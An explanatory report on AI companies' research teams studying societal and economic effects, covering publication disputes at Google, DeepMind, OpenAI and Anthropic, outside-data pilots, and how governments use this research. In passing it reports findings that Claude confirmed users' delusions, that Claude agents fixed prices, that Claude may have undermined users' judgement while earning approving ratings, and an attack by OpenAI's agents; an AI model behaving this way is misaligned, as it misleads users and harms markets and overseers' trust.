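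Several of these teams also produce work that their company uses. Google DeepMind includes manipulation tests in its release decisions, and Anthropic says that its Societal Impacts team turns findings into new evaluations and changes to Claude. But Microsoft closed its Ethics and Society team even though the team worked closely with product designers. Useful work may protect a team only if the people in charge of the product want its help and don't see it as a reason for delay.

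A legal duty should protect this work better, because a company can't drop the work when its priorities change. For example, companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, which gives Google DeepMind a reason to keep people who can test for it. There seems to be no similar duty to study how a model affects employment, or how it behaves in a market full of other companies' agents.

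Outside funding mostly supports research on the subject rather than the companies' own teams. The grants from Google DeepMind's partners go to researchers elsewhere, and Anthropic's $200 million is also spent outside the company. If either company closed its team, some of this research would continue at universities, but probably without the company's usage data.

About ten known cases are too few to show that any of these features made a team last. The features tend to occur together, and a team that lasts for years has more time to find a sponsor and a use for its work. The sample is also biased, since journalists are more likely to notice the end of a named team at a famous company than the departure of three researchers from an unnamed group.

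Money alone could explain much of the difference. Meta, Twitter, Microsoft and Amazon were all cutting costs in 2022 and 2023, whereas Anthropic built its Institute while its revenue was growing very fast. Anthropic's teams haven't yet been through a year when the company had to shrink.

A team can also shrink well before it closes. Microsoft's Ethics and Society team had already lost about three-quarters of its members when the company shut it down, and Meta's Responsible AI team had shrunk months before it closed. If companies published the size of these teams every year, outsiders could see a decline before the team closed.

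## Can these researchers publish findings that hurt their employer?

They can publish some damaging findings, but the company usually decides which. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have released results that could embarrass them. But researchers at Google and OpenAI have said that their employers blocked, softened or discouraged other work.

### Influence without falsification

Suppose an economist at an AI company suspects that businesses hire fewer graduates after they buy the company's agents. The company could influence what the public learns about this in at least six ways without falsifying anything.

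| Means of influence | What the company could do |
|---|---|
| Choice of question | Have the economist study how many hours the agents save, not how many graduates businesses hire |
| Access to data | Provide records of individual users but not of business customers |
| Review before publication | Reject the paper for leaving out research on new jobs |
| Delay | Hold the paper until a newer agent has replaced the one in the study |
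| Wording | Change "stopped hiring graduates" to "adjusted their hiring mix" |
| Reporting line | Put the economist under the executive who deals with governments and the press |

Review rights, which let a company check, delay, change or block research before publication, also have legitimate uses. Reviewers can stop a paper from exposing users' private conversations, and a short delay can give engineers time to fix a security hole. Which objections reviewers may raise and who makes the final decision matter more than whether review happens at all. A company's influence over which questions get studied is the hardest to detect, because a study that nobody started leaves no draft for an employee to leak.

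### Google and the "stochastic parrots" paper

The best-documented dispute occurred at Google in 2020, because both sides' emails became public. Timnit Gebru, who led the Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, had co-written "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots," a paper about the risks of large language models. Google's search engine already used such a model.

MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) describes a draft which argued that training large language models used a great deal of energy, that their training data was too large for anyone to check for racist and sexist language, and that their fluent text could easily fool people. The draft also argued that companies were neglecting research on models that might understand language.

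Google told Gebru to retract the paper. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces her account and that of Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research. Dean wrote that the authors gave reviewers one day's notice when Google required two weeks, and that the paper ignored newer research on making models more efficient and less biased.

Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comments. A senior manager then ordered the paper's retraction at a meeting called with a few hours' notice. Her own manager could read her the criticisms from a confidential document, but she wasn't allowed to know who wrote them. Gebru set conditions for staying, including that Google tell her the names of everyone consulted. Google says it accepted her resignation,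 while Gebru says Google fired her.

Dean may have been right about some of the science. At a staff meeting in February 2021, he objected to citing environmental data that was "off by close to a factor of a hundred", and Gebru defended her paper's citation. But a wrong figure is normally a reason to correct a paper, not to retract it, and the conference's reviewers had not yet examined the paper. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said the company had always checked his papers for sensitive information and never for the quality of their literature review. One person's experience can't establish Google's usual practice, but it suggests that Google reviewed this paper in an unusual way.

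Dean later apologised for how he had handled Gebru's exit, according to NDTV, but the apology did not cover the decision about the paper.

Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had taken confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of the company. A source told Axios that she had been searching company emails for evidence that Google had discriminated against Gebru. Her dismissal is weaker evidence about publication because Google's stated reason did not involve a paper.

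Google failed to suppress the paper. A version appeared online in January 2021 without a Google affiliation and listed "Shmargaret Shmitchell" as an author. Mitchell said her real name was missing because of a company order. It helped that some of the authors worked elsewhere. Emily Bender, a co-author with a permanent post at the University of Washington, could discuss the paper with reporters without risking her job.

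### The "sensitive topics" review

Google had tightened its review of research several months before Gebru left. A Reuters investigation, republished by Insurance Journal as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), found that the company asked researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing any of dozens of subjects, including China, the oil industry and bias in Google's own services. Reuters couldn't determine whether Gebru's paper had gone through this process.

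Reuters found three papers that changed after comments from inside the company:

- A draft about recommendation systems, such as the one YouTube uses, warned that they could promote disinformation and unfair results. The published version says that they can promote accurate information and fairness. A senior manager had told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", while adding that they shouldn't hide the real challenges.
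- A paper on understanding foreign languages toned down a reference to mistakes by Google Translate.
- A paper showing that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text lost its discussion of the legal risks, after more than 100 emails between researchers and reviewers.

Nicholas Carlini, a co-author of the third paper, complained about the edits in an email to hundreds of colleagues. BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021) quotes him as saying that lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks". Google replied that it had no problem with the paper's subject and had corrected legal terms that had been used inaccurately.

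Google has a reasonable defence of the legal edits, since few companies would let an employee suggest in print that their products break privacy law. The change to the paper on recommendation systems is harder to defend, because it replaced a danger described in the draft with a benefit.

Dean said Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year, so the three papers are a small share. But Reuters could count only the cases that employees described to its reporters. Dean also admitted that the review "is and was confusing". Google promised clearer rules and a questionnaire to identify risky projects, and said most papers wouldn't need extra checks.

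### Google DeepMind's tighter rules

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). Márquez says in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* that the company waited six months to release generative AI papers it considered "strategic". One researcher could no longer imagine it publishing the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, which rivals such as OpenAI built on.

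A company that has given its competitors such a valuable idea has an obvious commercial reason to be more careful, but that reason doesn't explain everything in the report. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says that Google DeepMind also blocked comparisons that made its Gemini models look bad, though publishing them wouldn't help a competitor build a model. According to the article, it also blocked some papers about weaknesses in other companies' models because it didn't want to seem hostile.

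Google DeepMind acknowledged that its publication policy had changed but said it still shared a lot of research. Under the new rules, it published a 2026 study of manipulation, which showed that Gemini could persuade people to change their minds about policy and money. The reported restrictions were mostly about technical secrets and comparisons between models, so they don't show that the company blocks research on social harm, though they give its managers more opportunities to do so.

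Delay can also make a negative finding less useful. If a company takes six months to publish a study of a chatbot's effects, users may have moved to a newer model by then. Critics can't easily use the study against the current product, and the company can say it has already fixed the problem.

### OpenAI's economists

In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left partly for this reason. One was Tom Cunningham, who co-authored the company's large study of how people use ChatGPT. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025).

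OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesman said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and that the team's analysis was rigorous and covered disruption as well as benefits.

After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff in a memo that the company should "build solutions" as well as publish on hard subjects, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*. Kwon argued that people expect OpenAI to take responsibility for the effects of the technology it releases. That is a reasonable expectation of the company as a whole. But if researchers must have a solution before they can publish, OpenAI will publish findings with no easy solution last, and these could include evidence of widespread job losses.

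The team's place in the company adds to the concern. According to WIRED's report, as summarised in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, known for managing political crises. Lehane could have influenced the team without blocking any papers, since economists may choose safer questions on their own if they know that their boss's boss has to defend the company in Washington.

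This case is less well documented than Google's. The accounts come mostly from anonymous sources, and they don't identify a paper that OpenAI blocked or compare a draft with its published version. OpenAI has also published unwelcome material since then, including the 2026 framework that put 18% of US jobs at higher risk of automation in the short term. But Miles Brundage, who led the AGI Readiness team, made a similar complaint when he left in 2024, saying that so many people by then reviewed OpenAI's work that he found it hard to publish on every topic he cared about.

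According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026 for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. One of the researchers said the company fired them for putting safety before its short-term interests.

### Anthropic's unwelcome results

Anthropic has published many findings that most companies would prefer to keep quiet, including that Claude has confirmed users' delusions, that Claude agents have fixed prices, and that the company has hired a smaller share of beginners for technical roles.

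However, warnings about AI can also help Anthropic, which sells itself as the careful company. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it frightened people to get rules that suited it. His accusation is about motives, and Anthropic's warnings could be both sincere and profitable.

Findings that hurt Anthropic's sales or contradict its public message are better evidence of independence than general warnings about AI. There are at least two. Its researchers found that users gave more approving ratings to conversations in which Claude might have been undermining their judgement, which reflects badly on Claude in particular and on a common way to measure customer satisfaction. Its economists also reported that AI had had no significant effect on the US labour market so far, although their chief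 executive was warning of large job losses. Publishing a study that showed businesses got less from Claude than they paid for it would be an even harder test of independence.

Anthropic's structure raises some of the same questions as OpenAI's. Unlike Lehane, Jack Clark gave up his policy job to lead the Anthropic Institute's researchers, but as a co-founder he has a personal stake in the company's success. Anthropic says its studies of usage data go through legal and privacy review. It doesn't seem to have published any rules on who can stop a staff paper for other reasons.

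### Why published results can't settle the question

Suppose company A finishes 14 studies, four of them with unwelcome results, and publishes all 14. Company B finishes 20 studies, ten of them with unwelcome results. It publishes the ten with welcome results and the four least damaging of the rest.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Studies finished | 14 | 20 |
| Unwelcome results | 4 | 10 |
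| Studies published | 14 | 14 |
| Unwelcome results published | 4 | 4 |
| Studies held back | 0 | 6 |

The public sees 14 papers from each company, four of them unwelcome, and has no reason to trust one company more than the other. Company B may even get credit for honesty while it hides its six worst results. Publishing more bad news wouldn't show readers which company to trust, because they still wouldn't know how much was left unpublished.

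A company may publish no bad news because its products are fairly harmless or its researchers never looked for harm, not necessarily because it is hiding something. Leaks can reveal some unpublished studies, but they depend on how many employees are unhappy and willing to take risks. Google's problems may be better known than other companies' partly because its staff protested openly, with nearly 2,700 employees signing a letter supporting Gebru.

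### Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies of Claude's users. Each study used about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The researchers wrote questions for Anthropic Insights, a tool that has Claude read and group conversations, and received only the resulting categories and totals.

Anthropic limited its review rights to four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, confidential company information, and the accuracy of the research. Under the agreements, the researchers may publish findings that are inconvenient for the company.

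Before handing over the results, Anthropic's staff read every category and altered or removed some of them. The company published the following figures for the categories that Claude had created from open-ended answers:

| Partner | Subject | Categories altered or removed | Conversations affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | How people work with Claude | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | How people feel while using Claude | 3.33% | 3.85% |
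| METR, a non-profit that tests AI models | How much time coding agents save | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The Oxford figures leave out one whole question, which Anthropic removed because it strongly suspected that bad wording had produced misleading categories.

Anthropic says that it shared most of the evidence of people misusing Claude and withheld only descriptions of how they got around its safeguards. Withholding these is reasonable because publishing a working method would help others copy it, but the descriptions could also show that the safeguards are weak. Anthropic gave the researchers brief reasons for each change, and according to its appendix on the pilot, the Societal Impacts team made the final decision. That is better than leaving it to the marketing department, but the decision still stayed inside the company. The public data contains exactly what the researchers received, so nobody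 can use it to check what Anthropic removed.

The right to request changes for accuracy is the one most open to abuse. Google's objection to Gebru's paper was also about its quality. In the pilot, Anthropic used this right to request corrections to descriptions of how its tool works, and it says the conclusions are the researchers' alone.

The early findings haven't tested that promise much. The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, such as ones that affect others or are hard to undo. METR's preliminary results suggest that newer models save programmers more time, a finding Anthropic would welcome. If a partner found that Claude often gave harmful legal advice, the public would learn more about how well the agreement works.

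The pilot was also slow and expensive. The partnerships began in February, and two of the three groups were still completing their reports when Anthropic described the results in late August. Anthropic's own researchers can spend weeks rewording their questions, but the outside groups couldn't because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They had to test their questions on public chats instead, which was less reliable. Anthropic hasn't decided whether it can run the programme on a larger scale.

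OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange is larger but defines the company's review rights more loosely. In its call for proposals, OpenAI (2026) offered each project a $25,000 grant, $7,500 a month for an assistant or contractor, and access to approved data under a confidentiality agreement. Researchers control their study design and analysis but must share intermediate findings and coordinate publication with OpenAI. The company says this will ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context".

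The last phrase is so broad that a reviewer could ask a researcher who finds job losses to add a page on productivity, much as Dean complained that Gebru's paper left out efforts to reduce the harms it described. The terms are preliminary, and a signed agreement could be stricter. OpenAI has chosen 14 researchers or teams, whose work will be the first real test of how it uses its power to review. They include Anders Humlum, whose Danish study found almost no effect of chatbots on pay or hours.

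### What could make the research more independent

Contracts can limit a company's grounds for objecting to a paper and set a deadline for its objections. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a stronger arrangement than the pilot's. A team from METR gets access similar to an employee's and publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks. According to a Ukrainian report on InternetUA, Anthropic can't veto publication but can require cuts in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the cuts were justified.

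That last right partly solves the problem of company B, because readers learn that something is missing even if they don't learn what. But the arrangement covers risk assessments, not studies of work or public life, and it doesn't protect Anthropic's own researchers. Anthropic also chose its pilot partners from groups it already knew and trusted, and whatever the contract says, a group that wants more data next year has a reason to soften its criticism. METR took part in the pilot, assesses Anthropic's risks and investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents, so much outside scrutiny depends on one organisation keeping its access.

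**Preregistration** means publicly recording a study's question and method before anyone knows the result. If company B had registered all 20 of its studies, anyone could see that six had never appeared. Preregistration would suit planned experiments such as Anthropic's office market. It would work less well for searching conversations for unexpected problems, since the researchers don't know in advance what they will find. It also can't reveal a study that managers refused to approve.

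**Outside access to data** is the best remedy for companies choosing which questions get studied, because independent researchers can ask questions a company would rather avoid. It also lets two groups study the same subject. For example, readers will be able to compare the conclusions of METR's project with those of a similar one by Anthropic's economists. For privacy reasons, OpenAI rules out ever sharing conversations with outside economists, and Anthropic shares only totals. Outsiders therefore still rely on the companies' tools and descriptions of the data.

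**Legal duties to disclose** would help where voluntary promises have failed, because a law could set a deadline and a penalty. Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that Google was late with the safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing it of breaking its commitments. OpenAI had also published the safety document for its Deep Research product weeks late, according to Fortune.

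If a law required companies to publish every harmful finding, the easiest way to comply would be to stop looking for harm. The law could avoid this by requiring companies to measure particular things and publish the results on fixed dates. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures of this kind, checked by outsiders, on how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee agents and how companies use their computing power. These figures don't cover users or jobs, but a company could report the share of conversations with signs of delusion in the same way. Fixed measurements would still miss any harm that lawmakers hadn't thought of, so independent researchers would need enough access to look for other harms.

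## Has this research changed government policy?

There seems to be no documented case of a government making a decision it wouldn't have made without this research. Governments do cite the companies' research on work, and economists at one international body have based estimates on Anthropic's usage data. The UK has gone furthest, with a public institute that four AI companies have agreed to help.

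"Influence" can mean anything from a footnote to a new law. Suppose an AI company publishes a study showing that accountants now hand most of their bookkeeping to AI. Governments could respond in four ways:

| Degree of influence | Example |
|---|---|
| Citation | A ministry mentions the study in a report |
| Use of data | The statistics office puts the company's figures into its own forecast |
| Adoption of an idea | A politician proposes that every AI company publish such figures |
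| Changed decision | The government pays to retrain bookkeepers and wouldn't have done so without the study |

A changed decision is the hardest kind of influence to prove, because nobody can observe what the government would have done without the research. Good evidence would be an official who credits the study, or a plan that changed soon after the study came out.

Most of the documented influence on policy comes from research on AI and work. The clearest sign that research on groups of agents has had influence is that ARIA, a British government agency, backed a 2026 funding call that a Google DeepMind paper helped inspire. The Habermas Machine has no known role in any public decision.

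### Footnotes and borrowed numbers

*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, uses very little company research. One footnote cites the Anthropic Economic Index to show that Israel and Singapore use Claude the most per person. The paper also cites a Google DeepMind article on the safe development of AGI, but only to show that Google wants to build AGI. For AI's effect on jobs, the council relied on outside studies and the official unemployment rate.

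"GPTs are GPTs", the paper on exposure that OpenAI researchers co-wrote, has reached further into government than citations of it show, because the White House Council of Economic Advisers also cites studies that use its ratings. One is the Stanford study of young workers, which used the ratings to rank jobs. Another is by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who used them to estimate that AI would raise US GDP by only about 1% to 1.6% over ten years. However, the council argued that the surge in AI investment in early 2025 seemed to rule out the lowest growth estimates, and Acemoglu's is the lowest in its table.

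In *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, International Monetary Fund (IMF) economists Fan and Nguyen (2026) used five waves of the Economic Index to calculate how concentrated the value of AI use is among occupations in each country. A score near 1 means that a small group of professionals accounts for almost all of the value. Developing economies scored close to 1, while high-income economies averaged 0.4 to 0.5. Fan and Nguyen also estimated that the time AI saves is worth $2.7 trillion a year in wages, or 3.4% of GDP.

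These figures have the same limits as the data behind them. If a country's programmers use Claude while its teachers and shopkeepers use ChatGPT, AI use there will look more concentrated than it is. Also, an IMF working paper is research by IMF staff, not IMF advice to a government.

### From the Economic Index to a British institute

The UK is the best documented case because its government published a document at each stage. In February 2025, the month the Economic Index began, Dario Amodei and Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, signed the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025). It names the Index as a source of information on how AI is entering the economy. The agreement is voluntary and not legally binding.

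The Australian Government (2026) signed a similar agreement with Anthropic that proposes using the Index to study natural resources, agriculture, healthcare and financial services. Chatbot conversations may be a poor guide to mining and farming, where much of the work is physical.

In January 2026 Britain's new AI and Future of Work Unit reviewed the evidence on jobs in the UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026). Three of its 21 footnotes cite work from frontier AI companies:

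- An Anthropic study supports the claim that people use agents more for automation than for help with their own work. The study was about software development, but the claim is about agents in general.
- OpenAI's GDPval supports a claim about how well the best models do professional work.
- Google DeepMind's report on AI assistants supports a general remark about how reliable agents could affect the labour market.

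The unit used an IMF measure of exposure instead of the one from "GPTs are GPTs", and warned that researchers had done little to check such measures against what later happened to jobs.

The unit mainly concluded that there wasn't yet enough evidence to answer the most important policy questions. It didn't know whether AI was causing the fall in hiring, who was most at risk, how many new jobs AI would create or how quickly workers could move into them. It also wanted to know how the tasks within each job were changing. Usage data can directly help answer only this last question, because it doesn't show whom employers later hire.

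The UK government responded by creating the AI Economics Institute, which is run jointly by the Treasury and the technology department and absorbed the Future of Work Unit. *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026), published in June, names the Nobel Prize-winning economist Simon Johnson as its chair. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft signed a joint statement promising to share insights about AI use in the UK, "including by building on data and analysis already published by labs", but it doesn't commit them to share any particular unpublished data.

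The British government cited company research and agreed that usage data should inform policy. None of the three British documents contains an official calculation based on the Economic Index, although the 2025 agreement proposed using it.

The UK would probably have created the institute without the companies' research. The January assessment drew mostly on universities, international organisations and official statistics, and company data can't fill most of the gaps it found. The companies' research more plausibly affected the institute's design. The UK government said it wanted to work with AI companies because they "observe usage at scale", though it added that each has only a partial view. The institute doesn't set policy, so it will still have to persuade the departments that do to act on its findings.

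### Bills in the US Congress

In November 2025 Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require major companies and federal agencies to report quarterly on layoffs and other job effects related to AI. They would also have to report new hires, according to Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* (2025).

In a press release from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2025), Hawley said experts expected AI to push unemployment as high as 10 to 20% within five years. Amodei had publicly warned of the same range earlier that year, but his figure was a forecast rather than a finding by Anthropic's economists. If Hawley had Amodei in mind, an executive's prediction influenced this bill more than the company's research did.

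A later U.S. Senate bill, the *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026*, resembles the research more closely. It would have the Labor Department run a public database of how people use AI, broken down by task, place and age and tracked over time. The Economic Index already covers tasks and places. The bill's opening findings also describe AI's most immediate effects as changes to tasks and skills rather than to whole occupations, which is how the companies' economists approach the subject.

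But the bill cites no company study, so the idea may have come from elsewhere. Congress was interested in this kind of information before any of the companies published usage data. In 2019, it told the Bureau of Labor Statistics to develop a strategy for understanding how automation and AI were changing employment, according to the Office of Rep. Tim Walberg.

*Warner, Budd Introduce Legislation to Collect Data on AI's Impact, Guide Lawmakers* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner, reports that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all support the bill. Participation would be voluntary, and federal agencies couldn't treat a company worse for refusing. The Labor Department couldn't reveal which company had supplied which data. A company that deliberately misrepresented its data could face a court order, but the bill sets no fine.

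The data would also have to be at least 91 days old when a company submitted it, which would remove much of the speed that makes company data attractive.

Voluntary participation could make the database misleading. Suppose company A handles 900 million conversations, 4% of them about programming, and company B handles 100 million, 40% of them about programming. Together they handle 76 million programming conversations, or 7.6% of the total. The database would show 4% if only A took part and 40% if only B did. If A joined a year after B, programming's share would appear to fall from 40% to 7.6% even though nobody had changed their behaviour. Readers might struggle to find out why, because the Workforce Transparency Act forbids attributing data to a company.

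Other members of Congress want the government to collect the data itself. The AWARE Act would have the Bureau of Labor Statistics measure the use of AI at work and its effects on hiring, wages and hours. A House committee approved it 19 to 14 in June 2026, according to the CHRO Association's *Newly introduced bill would expand data collection on AI job impacts*. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act would add questions about AI to federal surveys, and its sponsors argued for it at a Senate hearing in July (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026). Any of these bills that Congress hasn't passed by the end of its term in early January 2027 will lapse.

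### What the companies propose

The companies also use their research to promote their own policy proposals. Anthropic's *Economics* page lists data "to guide policy" as part of the team's purpose and links to the company's Economic Futures Program. Anthropic announced its $200 million for outside research on 10 June 2026, together with policy proposals and an essay by Amodei. A Senate committee held a hearing on AI the next day, according to PBS's *Senate Banking Committee holds hearing on artificial intelligence* (2026).

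PBS described the announcement as part of growing calls for the industry to cushion people from AI's disruptions. Anthropic's economists haven't yet found large disruptions, so the case for such policies rests mainly on forecasts, such as the three scenarios for 2030. Governments may still have to act on them, because setting up a training scheme or a new benefit can take years.

Some of the work could help a government choose between policies. Anthropic's economist Maxim Massenkoff and the independent researcher David Roodman reviewed the evidence on whether worker retraining programmes succeed. Anthropic's May research agenda also includes the question of whether AI companies, working with governments, could control how quickly AI spreads through each industry, much as central banks use interest rates to control inflation. If they could, a government might ask Anthropic to sell less Claude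 to industries that were losing jobs too quickly, which could be costly for the company.

In a note introducing Richmond's jobs framework, OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, presents the company's usage data and its collection of policy ideas, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), as parts of one effort to inform policymakers and others. Chatterji describes the policy ideas as a way to start a debate. Richmond's framework could help a government decide where to look for problems, but its figure of 18% of jobs at higher risk is not a forecast and would be a poor basis for a retraining budget.

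When Anthropic launched its Institute in March, it also announced a larger public policy team, under a separate leader, and its first office in Washington. A government reading the company's evidence should still check whether the proposed policy follows from it.

### Should governments rely on company data?

The best argument for using company data is speed. If businesses suddenly began handing whole jobs to agents, usage records might show it months before unemployment rose. The Institute plans to publish more detailed Index data more often to provide an early warning. Anthropic argues that it has information "that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess".

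In a March 2026 letter, nine U.S. senators from both parties told the federal statistical agencies that their work on AI "significantly lags behind non-governmental labor market data". Even if the AWARE Act became law, the Bureau of Labor Statistics would have 18 months to start collecting the figures the act requires, and AI could change a great deal in that time.

The argument against is that governments would depend on evidence from the companies they regulate. A company decides what to measure and can change its mind. For example, a ministry that tracked the Index's original automation figure would have lost it in June 2026. A national statistics office may also change its methods, but its job is to serve the public, and it doesn't sell the product it measures.

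Governments also buy from these companies. The British department that signed the 2025 agreement later chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website. According to Anthropic, the assistant will start by helping people find work and training. The agreement states that it doesn't affect future purchases, and there is no sign that the research influenced the choice. Still, officials who depend on a supplier may be slower to question its account of how AI affects jobs.

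The British government used a £400 billion estimate of AI's benefit to the economy that came from a report commissioned by Google. *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, acknowledged the source. The government now expects £120 billion by 2030, less than a third as much. The case shows that governments don't always check who paid for a convenient figure, but it doesn't discredit the companies' research teams, since a commissioned growth estimate is very different from a study of usage records.

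As a reasonable compromise, governments could treat company data as a reason to investigate, but not as sufficient evidence for a large spending decision. If the data showed a sudden rise in the automation of bookkeeping, a statistics office could survey accounting firms to find out whether they were cutting jobs or taking on more clients.

### Which official statistics could replace it?

Researchers could use several public sources to answer parts of the question. The senators suggested changes to three American surveys in their letter, and the British institute is exploring access to tax and statistical records.

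| What a government wants to know | Official source | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks people use AI for | Current Population Survey of US households | New questions about AI and tasks |
| Which jobs employers fill or cut because of AI | Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey of US employers | Occupations, wages and links to AI |
| How AI affects young people's careers over many years | US National Longitudinal Survey | A new group of young people and questions about AI |
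| How many businesses use AI | Existing business surveys in the US and UK | The same questions asked consistently |
| Whether jobs and pay are falling | UK payroll tax records | Wider access for researchers |

Consistent questions matter because current figures on AI use vary so much. In the White House report alone, 78% of organisations use AI by one measure, 45% of businesses pay for it, and about 10% of firms use it to produce goods and services. All three figures could be right because they measure different things, but a politician can choose whichever one suits their argument.

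Central banks already help produce some evidence without the AI companies. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. The team included economists from the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. Nine in ten executives said AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. On average, executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected a rise of 0.5%. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also found small and somewhat mixed effects on the US labour market so far.

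Governments can also run their own experiments. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, ran a pilot with the Future of Work Unit on how much AI helps people with common work tasks. *AI and the future of work* describes a study aimed at a representative sample of the UK workforce, which a company can't get by studying only its own customers. The pilot tested people and AI together, as Google DeepMind's sociotechnical researchers recommend, but this doesn't show that they inspired it.

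Surveys have weaknesses that more funding won't remove. An employer may not know whether AI caused a layoff, or may prefer to blame AI for a bad year. Workers may not remember how they used a chatbot last month. No household survey can measure how long an agent worked before anyone checked it, or how often its user rejected the result. Those details exist only in the companies' records, so a government that wants them will need the companies' cooperation or a disclosure law.
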